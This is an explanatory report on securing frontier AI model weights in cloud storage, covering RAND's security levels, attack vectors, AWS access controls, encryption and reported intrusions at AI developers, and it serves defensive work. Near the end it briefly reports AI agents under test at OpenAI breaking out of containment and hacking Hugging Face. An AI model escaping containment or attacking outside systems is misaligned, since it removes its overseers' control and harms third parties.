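# Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights in Cloud Storage: Access Controls, Configuration Standards and Their Limits

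## Model weights in the cloud and the controls around them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A large language model has billions or trillions of them. After training, they are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who can read those files can copy them. Frontier models, the most capable models of their day, come from a small number of companies, several of which sell access to a model over the internet while keeping the files to themselves. Protecting the weights therefore means controlling some very large files in data centres. Much of the work is setting up cloud storage properly, which means deciding who may open a file, who may use the key that decrypts it, which events to log and how much data may leave.

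### Why a copy is enough

Someone who holds a model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists two other requirements. The first is computing power for inference (running the finished model to produce answers), which RAND estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. That price assumes hardware that is already running. A newcomer would first have to rent or buy servers with enough memory, which might stop an amateur but would be little obstacle to a company or a state. The second requirement is the architecture, the design that determines how the weights combine, which RAND notes a thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

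Making the same weights from scratch requires the training data, the methods and the computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

The developer also loses control over how the model is used and cannot recall copies of the weights. A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that such people would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers towards caution.

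The number of known weight thefts depends on what counts as theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. A year and a half earlier, RAND counted at least one case and arguably two in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are consistent if "theft" means a break-in at the developer's own storage, since both companies had given copies to selected outsiders before the files spread. The absence of confirmed thefts is still weak evidence that none have occurred, because a careful thief leaves the original in place and the victim may never find out.

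Size matters to the defence, so it is worth working out once. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the technical name for the individual numbers. Developers commonly store each of them in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A portable drive can hold 2 terabytes, but that much data is conspicuous when sent over a network. RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender because it makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. RAND also observes that few tasks require a person to read the whole file freely. Most people who work with a model need its answers, or a tool that operates on it. The architecture is harder to guard because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more engineers and researchers have to know it.

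Theft of weights differs from distillation, in which an outsider trains a separate model to imitate another model's answers without obtaining the weight files. It also differs from the theft of research ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that these ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and can leak without any large transfer of data.

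### From the training cluster to accelerator memory

A weight file begins in a training cluster, a large group of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic used in training, such as Nvidia's graphics processors) joined by fast networks. During training, the weights are held in the chips' memory and change constantly. At intervals the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, so that a hardware failure does not force the company to restart the whole run. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a preprint proposing a defence for weights in accelerator memory, describes the parameters during training as short-lived and confined to a few closely managed clusters. This is true of the weights in the chips' memory, but saved checkpoints last until someone deletes them, and one from late in the run may be nearly as good as the finished model.

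Developers commonly keep checkpoints in object storage, a cloud service that stores files in named containers called buckets and serves them over a network interface. Teams that test the model for dangerous abilities, train it further on a narrower task, or compress it so that it costs less to run may each make a working copy in a different bucket or on a different disk, with its own permissions. A complete research copy is as valuable to a thief as the official one.

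When the company releases the model, it sends copies to inference servers, often in many data centres. Each server loads the weights from storage into its main memory, then over an internal connection into the memory of its accelerators. The serving software splits a 2-terabyte model across many chips. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights then stay unchanged in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs, which may cover millions of requests. They regard this as the more exposed phase because the files no longer change and sit on varied, often rented hardware in many locations.

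Encryption covers only part of this route. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has encrypted every new file in its storage service, S3, by default since 5 January 2023, according to its documentation page *Protecting data with server-side encryption*. But S3 decrypts the file for anyone who signs in and has permission to read it, and the same documentation states that for that person an encrypted file behaves exactly like an unencrypted one. Default encryption therefore helps if someone carries a disk out of the data centre, but not if someone steals the password of an employee who can read the bucket.

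Research copies in a bucket are encrypted in the same way. On a workstation or a server's own disk, encryption depends on whoever set up the machine. Once the inference server fetches the file, it holds the weights in main memory in readable form. Jain and colleagues report that the transfer from there to the accelerators is normally unencrypted too, unless the operator uses confidential computing, a hardware protection that they say most deployments forgo because it slows the service. The weights are also plaintext in accelerator memory, because the chip reads them for every piece of output and constant decryption would take too long. These details come from a single preprint, in which Jain and colleagues also propose a remedy for the gap they describe. There is little doubt, however, that a model in use must be decrypted somewhere, because today's accelerators calculate with readable numbers.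 The decrypted weights are protected by controls over who can reach the machine.

### How a cloud account is organised

A company rents cloud services through accounts, which hold its buckets, servers and keys. Every action in an account begins with a request, such as a request to create a bucket, start a server or read a file. Identity and access management (IAM) controls which requests are allowed. The details below are specific to AWS. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have counterparts to each component, with different names and defaults.

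AWS's *How IAM works* describes the sequence. A person or a program first proves its identity with a password, a key or a similar credential. It then sends a request, which carries the action it wants, the resource it wants to act on and some circumstances, such as the network address and the time. IAM collects the policies that apply, which are short written rules, and evaluates them together:

- Without any rule that fits, IAM refuses the request.
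- A rule that expressly allows the request overrides that default, provided that any limits the company has set for the whole organisation or for that identity allow it as well.
- A rule that expressly denies the request beats every rule that allows it.

The one large exception is the root user, the identity created with the account, which can generally do anything to the resources in that account. When an identity tries to read a bucket in a different account, both accounts must allow the request.

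Suppose the 2-terabyte model is stored in its own bucket. One policy allows the inference servers to read it, and another denies every read from outside the company's network. A laptop in a café cannot read the file, even with valid credentials, because the denial overrides any permission. Now suppose an engineer in a hurry adds a rule that lets every program in the account read every bucket. The system keeps working and no alert goes off, but every program in the account is now a possible route to the weights. A setting like this, which permits more than its owner intended, is a misconfiguration.

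Permissions usually attach to roles. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that provides temporary credentials. A researcher who needs to run a test takes on the testing role, receives credentials that expire, and afterwards returns to their previous permissions. Programs use roles too. The inference server in the example can read the bucket because its role has permission to do so. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen credential, unless the thief uses it quickly or can take on the role again.

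Encryption keys add another layer of access control. A key management service (KMS) holds the keys and controls who may use them. At AWS, users send requests to the service, and the master keys stay inside special hardware designed so that they never leave it in readable form. AWS explains that when a service encrypts data with a key that AWS owns, the customer can neither change the rules for that key nor see a record of its use. If the customer manages the key, the customer writes the rules, and every use can appear in the customer's log. Anyone reading the weights then needs permission for both the file and the key, so a single careless rule on the bucket is no longer enough to expose them. AWS recommends its own keys for convenience and customer-managed keys where control matters, as it does for frontier weights.

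The default settings are least favourable for logging. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records by default what AWS calls management events, such as the creation of a bucket. Reads of individual files are data events, and AWS's *Logging data events* states that CloudTrail does not record these unless the customer turns this on, at extra cost. The default is sensible for most companies' files, since a busy bucket can produce thousands of log entries in a short time, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. But if a developer kept the default, CloudTrail might show who created the bucket holding the weights but not who downloaded them.

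AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security duties between the provider and the customer. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that runs the service. The customer is responsible for its data, the choice of encryption and the permissions. Other duties depend on the service. AWS manages the operating system for a storage bucket, but on a rented server the customer must update the operating system and set the firewall, so the inference server leaves more for the developer to get wrong. In the example of the hurried engineer, the provider would have met all its duties even though the weights were exposed.

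A developer largely has to trust the provider to do its half of the security work. The developer cannot inspect the provider's staff or its other customers, and Jain and colleagues count both among the possible threats to weights on rented machines.

### Rented and owned data centres

Some developers run their own computing infrastructure, while others rent it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centres, but younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others.

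A company that serves a model from several clouds needs a copy in each, and must implement the same access policy in several permission systems whose rules and defaults differ. Anthropic is one example. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company obtains computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and that its own software distributes the work over four families of chips. The article draws on the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock market listing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors, and the prospectus warns that they may gain insight into how its business runs. That warning concerns commercial knowledge, and nothing in it suggests that a supplier has looked at weights.

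Anthropic also plans its own data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct. Forlini writes that partners will still obtain the sites and power and manage the buildings, and that Anthropic will lease the capacity. Ownership is therefore a matter of degree. A developer that runs everything itself still needs storage, identities, keys and logs, and it also takes on the duties a cloud provider would otherwise handle, from guarding the site to maintaining the software beneath the storage service.

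Under either arrangement, someone who has to judge the protection of a model can put three questions to it:

1. Who can read the weights? The answer includes every person and program with permission for any complete copy, and everyone who can grant that permission.
2. Who would notice if someone copied them? A log entry that nobody examines does not count.
3. How fast could the weights leave? Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 2 terabytes of the example need about four and a half hours; over ten gigabits per second, less than half an hour.

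The protection model weights need depends on the attacker, so RAND defines five security levels, from one that should stop amateurs to one meant to stop the most capable states.

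## Deciding which attackers to defend against

When a developer says that it protects a model at "security level 3" (SL3), it is using a term that RAND introduced in 2024. By then, several developers had published policies that required stronger security for more dangerous models, often naming the attackers a model should withstand, but RAND found that these policies lacked concrete plans for security measures. RAND provided two matching scales, one for attackers and one for defences. Later work has expanded SL3 into 262 separate requirements and produced a draft standard for SL5.

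### How RAND built the scales

The main evidence comes from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts. The rest came from government, the security industry and independent AI work, and two specialized in insider threats, meaning people who abuse access their employer has given them.

With these experts, RAND first sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources and called them operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It then listed attack vectors. A vector is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee. RAND accepted a vector if it could find a real attack that had used it. It also accepted vectors that most of the commenting experts considered new but likely, and a few for which several experts vouched although the evidence was not public. The list came to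 38 vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribes, extortion and planted employees

The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class of operation was to succeed with each vector. They then corrected and debated provisional scores in workshops. Because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. RAND discarded any estimate that known cases contradicted.

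RAND used these scores to assign defensive measures to security levels. It usually put a measure against a given attack vector into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that vector. The experts scored bribery at 1 for the two weakest attacker classes and 4 for OC3, so measures against bribery begin at SL3. RAND then revised the lists of measures in further rounds with the experts, partly to add backup layers in case one defence failed.

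### The five attackers and the five levels

The definitions below follow RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The figures for people, time and money are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker | People, time and budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise; several days; $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
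| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; several weeks; $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely stop most professional attacks that are untargeted or of moderate effort |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; several months; $1 million. Or an insider with far less money and skill | Major attack infrastructure, no access. The insider has significant access | SL3: can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
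| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations; a year; $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge; years; $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

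Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The class names are only illustrations, and RAND tells readers to classify an operation by its resources. A well-known criminal group that uses the same attack on thousands of companies counts as OC2 for that operation, but a campaign by the same group against one AI developer would be OC3. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

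RAND's claims about protection become weaker towards the top of the scale. It says an SL1 system "can likely" stop amateurs, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to stop most of the operations that level covers.

Each level includes every measure from the levels below. SL1 is largely what a company gets from a modern cloud provider with access controls, logging and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in). At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers, holds the encryption keys in a key management system and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3, staff must work with the weights through software that hinders copying, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. At SL4, the company builds critical protections into hardware, including a limit on how fast data can leave. At SL5, all weights except those serving customers are on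 a completely isolated network. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND notes that SL2 does not cover insiders, and that they are one of the biggest risks to a system protected at that level. A company can therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have its model stolen by one engineer with permission to read the bucket. RAND first includes insiders at OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets.

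### What the scores mean

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. The vectors below illustrate the range.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration or security policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
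| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side channels (reading secrets from a machine's emissions or timing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Misconfiguration scores rise by only one point from amateurs to the most capable states, perhaps because money can't create a mistake that isn't already there. Scores for stray copies rise more, which may be because a large team can search every disk and supplier until it finds one.

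Ten of the 38 vectors are open to OC1 (that is, they score above 1), 15 to OC2, 29 to OC3, 37 to OC4 and all 38 to OC5. The biggest increase, 14 vectors, comes between OC2 and OC3, so much of a company's work in moving from SL2 to SL3 concerns kinds of attack it did not previously have to consider, such as bribery and wiretaps.

RAND's text puts the number of vectors that are likely infeasible below OC4 at eight. RAND's own score table contains nine. Besides candidate placement and side channels, they are:

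- deliberate backdoors in security products
- model extraction, which means reconstructing weights from a model's answers
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of hardware built to resist tampering
- armed break-ins
- pressure on the company through what RAND calls organisational leverage
- military takeover

The count is eight without military takeover, the only vector that scores 1 for OC4 as well.

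These scores are easy to misread as the odds of losing the weights. The experts imagined an ordinary technology company at roughly SL1 as the victim, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker one useful step closer. A complete theft usually takes several steps. On the other hand, each score describes one operation, and a well-known company faces many. If an attack has a 20 percent chance of success and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

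1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89 percent

Real attempts are not fully independent, since all ten groups fail if the flaw they hope to exploit does not exist. Even so, a vector that RAND calls "likely infeasible" may still have up to a one-in-five chance of success per attempt.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and about SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they differed over details, some wanting slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed more widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to keep out everyone, including the most capable states. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

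Which view is right affects how a company should spend its money. If SL3 is enough, the isolated networks and special hardware of the higher levels slow down research without adding needed security. If no defense hinders OC5 attackers, that spending doesn't stop the most capable states either, and a developer that fears them has to ask whether it should build the model at all. RAND's levels are based on a middle position, in which each added layer stops some additional operations.

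The scores cannot settle the dispute because they describe attacks on a company at SL1, not one already at SL3. Direct evidence is also scarce because states and their victims don't publish most of what happens. RAND found that experts disagreed most about physical attacks, suppliers and human spies, which academic researchers seldom study. The experts also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and about whether limits on outgoing data work. They agreed that insiders are a serious danger.

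### What outsiders have taken so far

Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, according to press reports cited by RAND. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of a model said to approach GPT-4 in performance. Selected outsiders already had copies of both models, so the closest attack vector on RAND's list is "additional (less secure) copies", which even amateurs could exploit.

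In the known break-ins at frontier developers, intruders have taken information about the models. An outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, its internal messaging service. If so, the intruder could read what employees wrote about the model but did not get the weights.

The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign reached OpenAI through software packages that outside programmers publish for others to reuse. Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that malicious packages ran on two employees' devices and stole credentials. Those credentials gave access to a limited number of source code repositories and to the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications. The campaign also looked for AWS credentials across its victims,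 which an attacker could use to read any storage bucket the stolen identity had permission to read.

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's systems and reported what they had done. They began with a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's public forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* explains that the forum's server held sign-in tokens, which prove a user's identity, and that these tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees. Through an employee's account, the researchers reached the company's main internal code repository, where they proposed one harmless change to a document.

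Accounts differ slightly on how much they read. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, writes that they stopped before reading source code, while OpenAI found "limited reads" of code changes and of descriptive data about private repositories. OpenAI told Reuters (in a report carried by The Indian Express) that this repository does not contain model weights.

Three months later, the start-up Cathedral entered Anthropic's systems through third-party business software. The intruders saw meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that nobody reached the source code, the weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

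Both companies had an interest in how people understood the incident. Cathedral sells AI-based security to the US government, so a frightening report is good advertising, as Infobae points out. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

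The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and by the companies' accounts, neither the Hacktron nor the Cathedral intrusion changed that. Both intrusions became public because the intruders reported themselves. Anthropic says its monitoring had already flagged part of Cathedral's activity, but a thief or a foreign agency would not have disclosed the rest.

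A lack of publicly reported attacks is especially weak evidence about what states can do. RAND writes that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on publicly known cases would therefore understate states' capabilities. The public record is better evidence about weaker attackers, and it suggests that ordinary business software and forgotten connections between systems are common ways in.

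### How AI changes the scale

RAND classes an operation by how many people it employs, for how long and at what cost. AI that can find and use software flaws reduces all three. The experts gave their scores in 2024, and RAND marked several attack vectors as likely to change fast, including deception of staff and most attacks specific to AI.

In the Hacktron case, three people got from the forum to the code repository in under 72 hours and spent less than $3,000 on AI use, according to Infobae. In a rough comparison, the spending and the time fit within RAND's limits for OC2, and the time is close to OC1. Discourse fixed the flaw on the day it learned of it, which suggests that this was a zero-day. RAND had scored individual zero-days at 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so a small operation seems to have done something that the experts considered more typical of a criminal syndicate.

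One success does not prove that the score is out of date. A score of 2 means that 20 to 40 percent of attempts are expected to succeed, and failed attempts are rarely reported. The researchers were professionals, and the $3,000 does not include the value of their time.

Mint reports that on 23 July the researchers asked Claude to write code that exploited the flaw, using a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic makes available to qualified security specialists, and it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had written code that worked. The later attempt may have gained from the earlier work, but the people and the flaw were the same on both days, so the newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference.

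Cathedral's account supports the same conclusion. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the company's human researchers tried for a few days without success, and that its AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, then succeeded in less than 12 hours. This is weaker evidence about amateurs, because Cathedral is a specialist company that had raised $160 million.

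Whether amateurs can do the same depends on whether they can get the tools. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, said that until last year only a few thousand people were expert at finding such flaws, and that AI agents now give less skilled people the same ability. The security company ThreatDown found illicit access to accounts like Hacktron's on sale for as little as $800, within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 attacker. An account doesn't guarantee success, and ThreatDown has products to sell, but the price suggests that amateurs can afford access.

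AI should help attackers more with some of the 38 vectors than with others. It can search code, write convincing messages and try stolen credentials around the clock, but it cannot give a criminal group legal cover, access to a telephone company's network or an agent inside the data centre. Most of the vectors that RAND considers feasible only for states need such resources. A cautious planner might therefore assume that attacks using software flaws and deception are within reach of attackers one capability class lower than RAND judged in 2024, and keep RAND's scores for physical attacks and planted employees.

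Defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses and fix them. After the July incidents, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, and its president, Greg Brockman, said they found and repaired a number of serious problems.

Also in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of containment and hacked the company Hugging Face. This incident does not fit RAND's scale, which assumes that attackers are people who choose a target and pay for an operation. An agent already running inside a developer's systems is more like an insider than like any of the outside groups, which is another reason to doubt that SL2 is enough for a developer that tests such agents near its weights.

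### Choosing a level for two models

RAND (2024) suggests choosing a model's security level by weighing what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether others can already get the same abilities elsewhere. It does not prescribe a level for any particular model.

The first model sorts customer complaints and drafts replies. It performs about as well as freely downloadable models and showed no dangerous abilities in testing. A thief would gain little, and the company would bear most of the loss. A syndicate with an OC3 budget of $1 million would be unlikely to spend it on a model with a free substitute. The realistic attackers are therefore OC1 and OC2, which makes SL2 a reasonable target.

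Because AI has made software flaws easier to find, the company should install security updates faster than it would have in 2024 and check whether sign-ins from minor services also work on important ones. It should also reduce the number of people who can read the weights. That is an SL3 measure, but it takes little effort here and addresses part of the insider risk that SL2 does not cover.

The second model is among the most capable of its day, and in tests it gives expert help with attacks on power grids. No comparable model is available for download. Criminals could sell this ability and states could use it, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. SL2 is inadequate because a single employee could defeat it. SL3 is the minimum, but the target should be SL4 because SL3 does not cover the more than 100 operations a year that RAND thinks a leading state can run at OC4.

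The budget test worked for the first model but is unreliable here. RAND warns against judging safety by the price of an attack, such as $500,000 for a flaw in a web browser. A state that has already bought or developed such an attack pays far less to reuse it.

A top state might well give this model OC5 priority, so the developer also has to consider SL5. The developer cannot reach that level by the release date. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop. The developer can keep its research copies on an isolated network, serve customers from as few sites as possible and start work on the slower hardware measures while it completes SL3 and SL4. It can also delay the release.

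The chosen level has to apply to every complete copy. RAND stresses that extra spending on one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If the second model's official files are protected at SL4 but a test team keeps a copy in an SL1 bucket, an amateur needs to get past only the SL1 defences.

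## Storing the weights: copies, encryption keys and network boundaries

A developer can protect only the copies of a model that it knows about, so the first step is to list every complete copy. The developer then deletes the copies it doesn't need, moves the rest into a few central stores and configures those stores securely.

### Finding every copy

Besides the checkpoints and working copies already described, RAND warns of backups that the security team may not know about and "temporary" copies that a researcher forgot to delete. A search should cover at least these places:

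| Copy | Where to look | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Buckets and cluster disks that the training run used | Keep the few needed to resume or study the run |
| Backups | Backup services, other regions, old accounts | Keep a fixed number, protected like the original |
| Replicas for serving customers | Every data centre that runs the model | Keep while the model is in service |
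| Copies for testing and further training | Buckets and disks of research teams | Replace with access to a central copy |
| Partner deployments | The partner's own accounts and machines | Count them, and require deletion when the contract ends |
| Local disks | Workstations, laptops, portable drives | Delete |

File size is a useful but sometimes misleading clue. The 2-terabyte model from the earlier example takes up only half a terabyte when compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 4, and RAND notes that such versions still perform decently. Programs also tend to split a model into many files, so the search should add up the sizes of whole folders.

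Another clue is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A newer RAND publication, the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), recommends hashes for detecting changes to weights. Hashes can also identify exact copies, but not compressed or reformatted ones, because any change to the file changes its hash. Neither method finds copies on a disconnected drive or a partner's servers, so someone also has to ask the teams what they have copied and who they have sent it to.

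One forgotten copy can cancel most of the protection of the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has ten well-protected copies, each with a 1 percent chance of theft in a year, and one forgotten copy with a 30 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.70 ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent

Deleting the forgotten copy lowers the total risk to about 10 percent, while halving the risk to each of the ten good copies lowers it only to 33 percent.

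The known cases of data being exposed through copies, outside the main database's protections, involve data other than model weights. RAND cites attackers who reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and the theft of a laptop onto which a government employee had copied records of 17.5 million American veterans and service members.

### Deleting and centralising

SL2 requires weights to be kept only on servers, so the company must either prevent copies elsewhere or search for them regularly. At SL3, weights may exist in only a few centrally managed locations, and researchers can no longer copy them at will. A new data centre may still need a full copy, but several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve it and set the number of copies. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies.

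Hodgson and colleagues' guide calls for a central inventory of models in production. A developer should extend that inventory to checkpoints and test copies, since people are most likely to forget those.

Centralising the weights makes research harder, because someone who used to copy a checkpoint to their own server and experiment with it now has to work through the central store. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights and therefore breaks the SL3 rules. If a company bans private copies before it offers researchers another way to do this work, some of them will probably make copies secretly.

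### Setting up the store

The central store should have its own cloud account, with as few other programs in it as possible. In the earlier example, a hurried engineer let every program in an account read every bucket. In a separate account, the same mistake would expose the weights only to the few programs running there, because requests from other accounts need permission from both accounts. This adds administrative work, since every research job that reads the weights needs matching permissions in two accounts.

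Storage buckets that hold model weights should not be open to the public. AWS has four settings that together override any bucket rule that would open files to the internet. According to AWS's *ACCT.08*, buckets created since 28 April 2023 have this block on by default, but older buckets may not. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* warns that if the developer sets the block only on individual buckets, a user who can change a bucket's policy could add a rule that lets them disable it.

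Since November 2025, a company has been able to set the block once for all the accounts it manages together as an organisation. New accounts inherit it automatically, as AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025) explains. While it applies, administrators of individual accounts cannot change their own settings. The block does not delete unsafe access rules, so a bucket with such a rule may become public again if someone removes the block. The developer should delete those rules as well.

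"Public" also has a narrow meaning here. AWS does not count a rule as public if it admits one named outside account, or if it admits anyone from a fixed range of network addresses no broader than a "/8", which contains 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) addresses. The block does not affect these rules, so the developer still has to check who the remaining rules let in.

With the block on, researchers cannot publish a dataset or a demonstration from these accounts. The organisation-wide version turns on all four settings together, but the company can apply it to selected accounts, leaving one out for material it wants to publish.

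**Weights should not be shared through long-lived links.** Cloud storage can produce a signed link that lets anyone who has it open files without signing in. Blocking public access does not stop such a link, because the request carries the permissions of the person or key that signed the link. Anyone who finds the link in an email or published code can use it until it expires. The simplest policy for weights is to allow no links. Where one is unavoidable, Microsoft (2023) advised limiting it to the smallest set of files, such as a single file, and to an hour or less. Banning links takes away a quick way for researchers to send files to colleagues, and limiting them means a long transfer of many files may need several links.

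**Private network paths only.** A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a private network within the provider's data centres. The bucket can refuse any request that does not come from a named VPC, which stops an outsider with a stolen password or a leaked link. The rule has to name the exact network, because any AWS customer can create a VPC. AWS counts a rule that admits "any VPC" as public. The rule should also deny all other networks, not just allow the right one, because a role in the same account as the bucket might otherwise use its own permission to read the bucket from anywhere.

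Researchers then have to work on machines inside the network, and some convenient tools, including some of the provider's own, stop working. The rule does not protect against an intruder who already controls one of those machines. The intruder might even use the private path to copy weights into their own bucket at the same provider, so the path should lead only to the developer's buckets. Limits on how much data can leave add another barrier.

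A replication rule automatically copies new files from one bucket to another, and developers may use one to supply distant data centres. An attacker who pointed a rule at an outside account would receive every future checkpoint without having to break in again. The developer should restrict replication to a list of its own accounts and withhold the decryption key from any other replication job. Opening a new site then takes longer, because someone has to approve the destination first.

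When versioning is on, cloud storage keeps the old version of a file that someone overwrites or deletes. This guards against mistakes and sabotage, which matters because replacing a lost model could mean repeating the whole training run. But it also means that a complete copy of a deleted file remains, and anyone with permission to read old versions can retrieve it.

Only a few people should therefore be able to delete versions permanently, and the store should remove old ones after a set period. If each model has its own master key, destroying the key makes every file encrypted under it unreadable, including backups that the search missed, but doesn't affect copies someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere. Researchers may have to wait for permission to clear space, and they will occasionally lose an old checkpoint they later want to study.

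Even with all these settings in place, an ordinary bucket probably does not meet SL3, because ordinary object storage keeps many customers' files on the same machines. At that level, RAND wants weights and encryption keys on machines that the developer shares with no other organisation, in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. A developer aiming for SL3 has to rent dedicated machines or run its own, and loses some of the cloud's flexibility.

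### How envelope encryption works

Cloud storage usually protects large files with envelope encryption. One key encrypts the file, and a second key encrypts the first. The first is called the data key and the second the master key. For the 2-terabyte model, it works like this:

1. The storage service asks the key management service (KMS) for a data key.
2. KMS creates one and returns it in two forms, as AWS's *Generate data keys* describes. One is readable, and the other is encrypted under the master key.
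3. The storage service encrypts the weights with the readable data key, then erases that key from memory.
4. It stores the encrypted data key alongside the encrypted weights.
5. When someone asks to read the weights, the storage service sends the encrypted data key to KMS.
6. KMS checks whether the caller may use the master key. If so, it decrypts the data key and returns it.
7. The storage service decrypts the weights and sends them to the caller.

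The second key saves a great deal of traffic because KMS handles only the data key, typically 256 bits (32 bytes), while the 2 terabytes stay with the storage service. It also reduces the problem of guarding many data keys to guarding one master key. AWS points out that a company could encrypt that key under another, but eventually one key has to remain readable. AWS keeps that last key inside hardware security modules, the special hardware mentioned earlier.

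Encryption protects the weights if someone steals the disk, but not if someone steals a researcher's credentials. The disk holds the encrypted weights and perhaps the encrypted data key, so a thief without permission to use the master key cannot get past step 6. A thief using the researcher's credentials passes that step and receives the readable weights in step 7.

Withdrawing permission afterwards only prevents further reads. It cannot lock weights that a thief has already downloaded in readable form.

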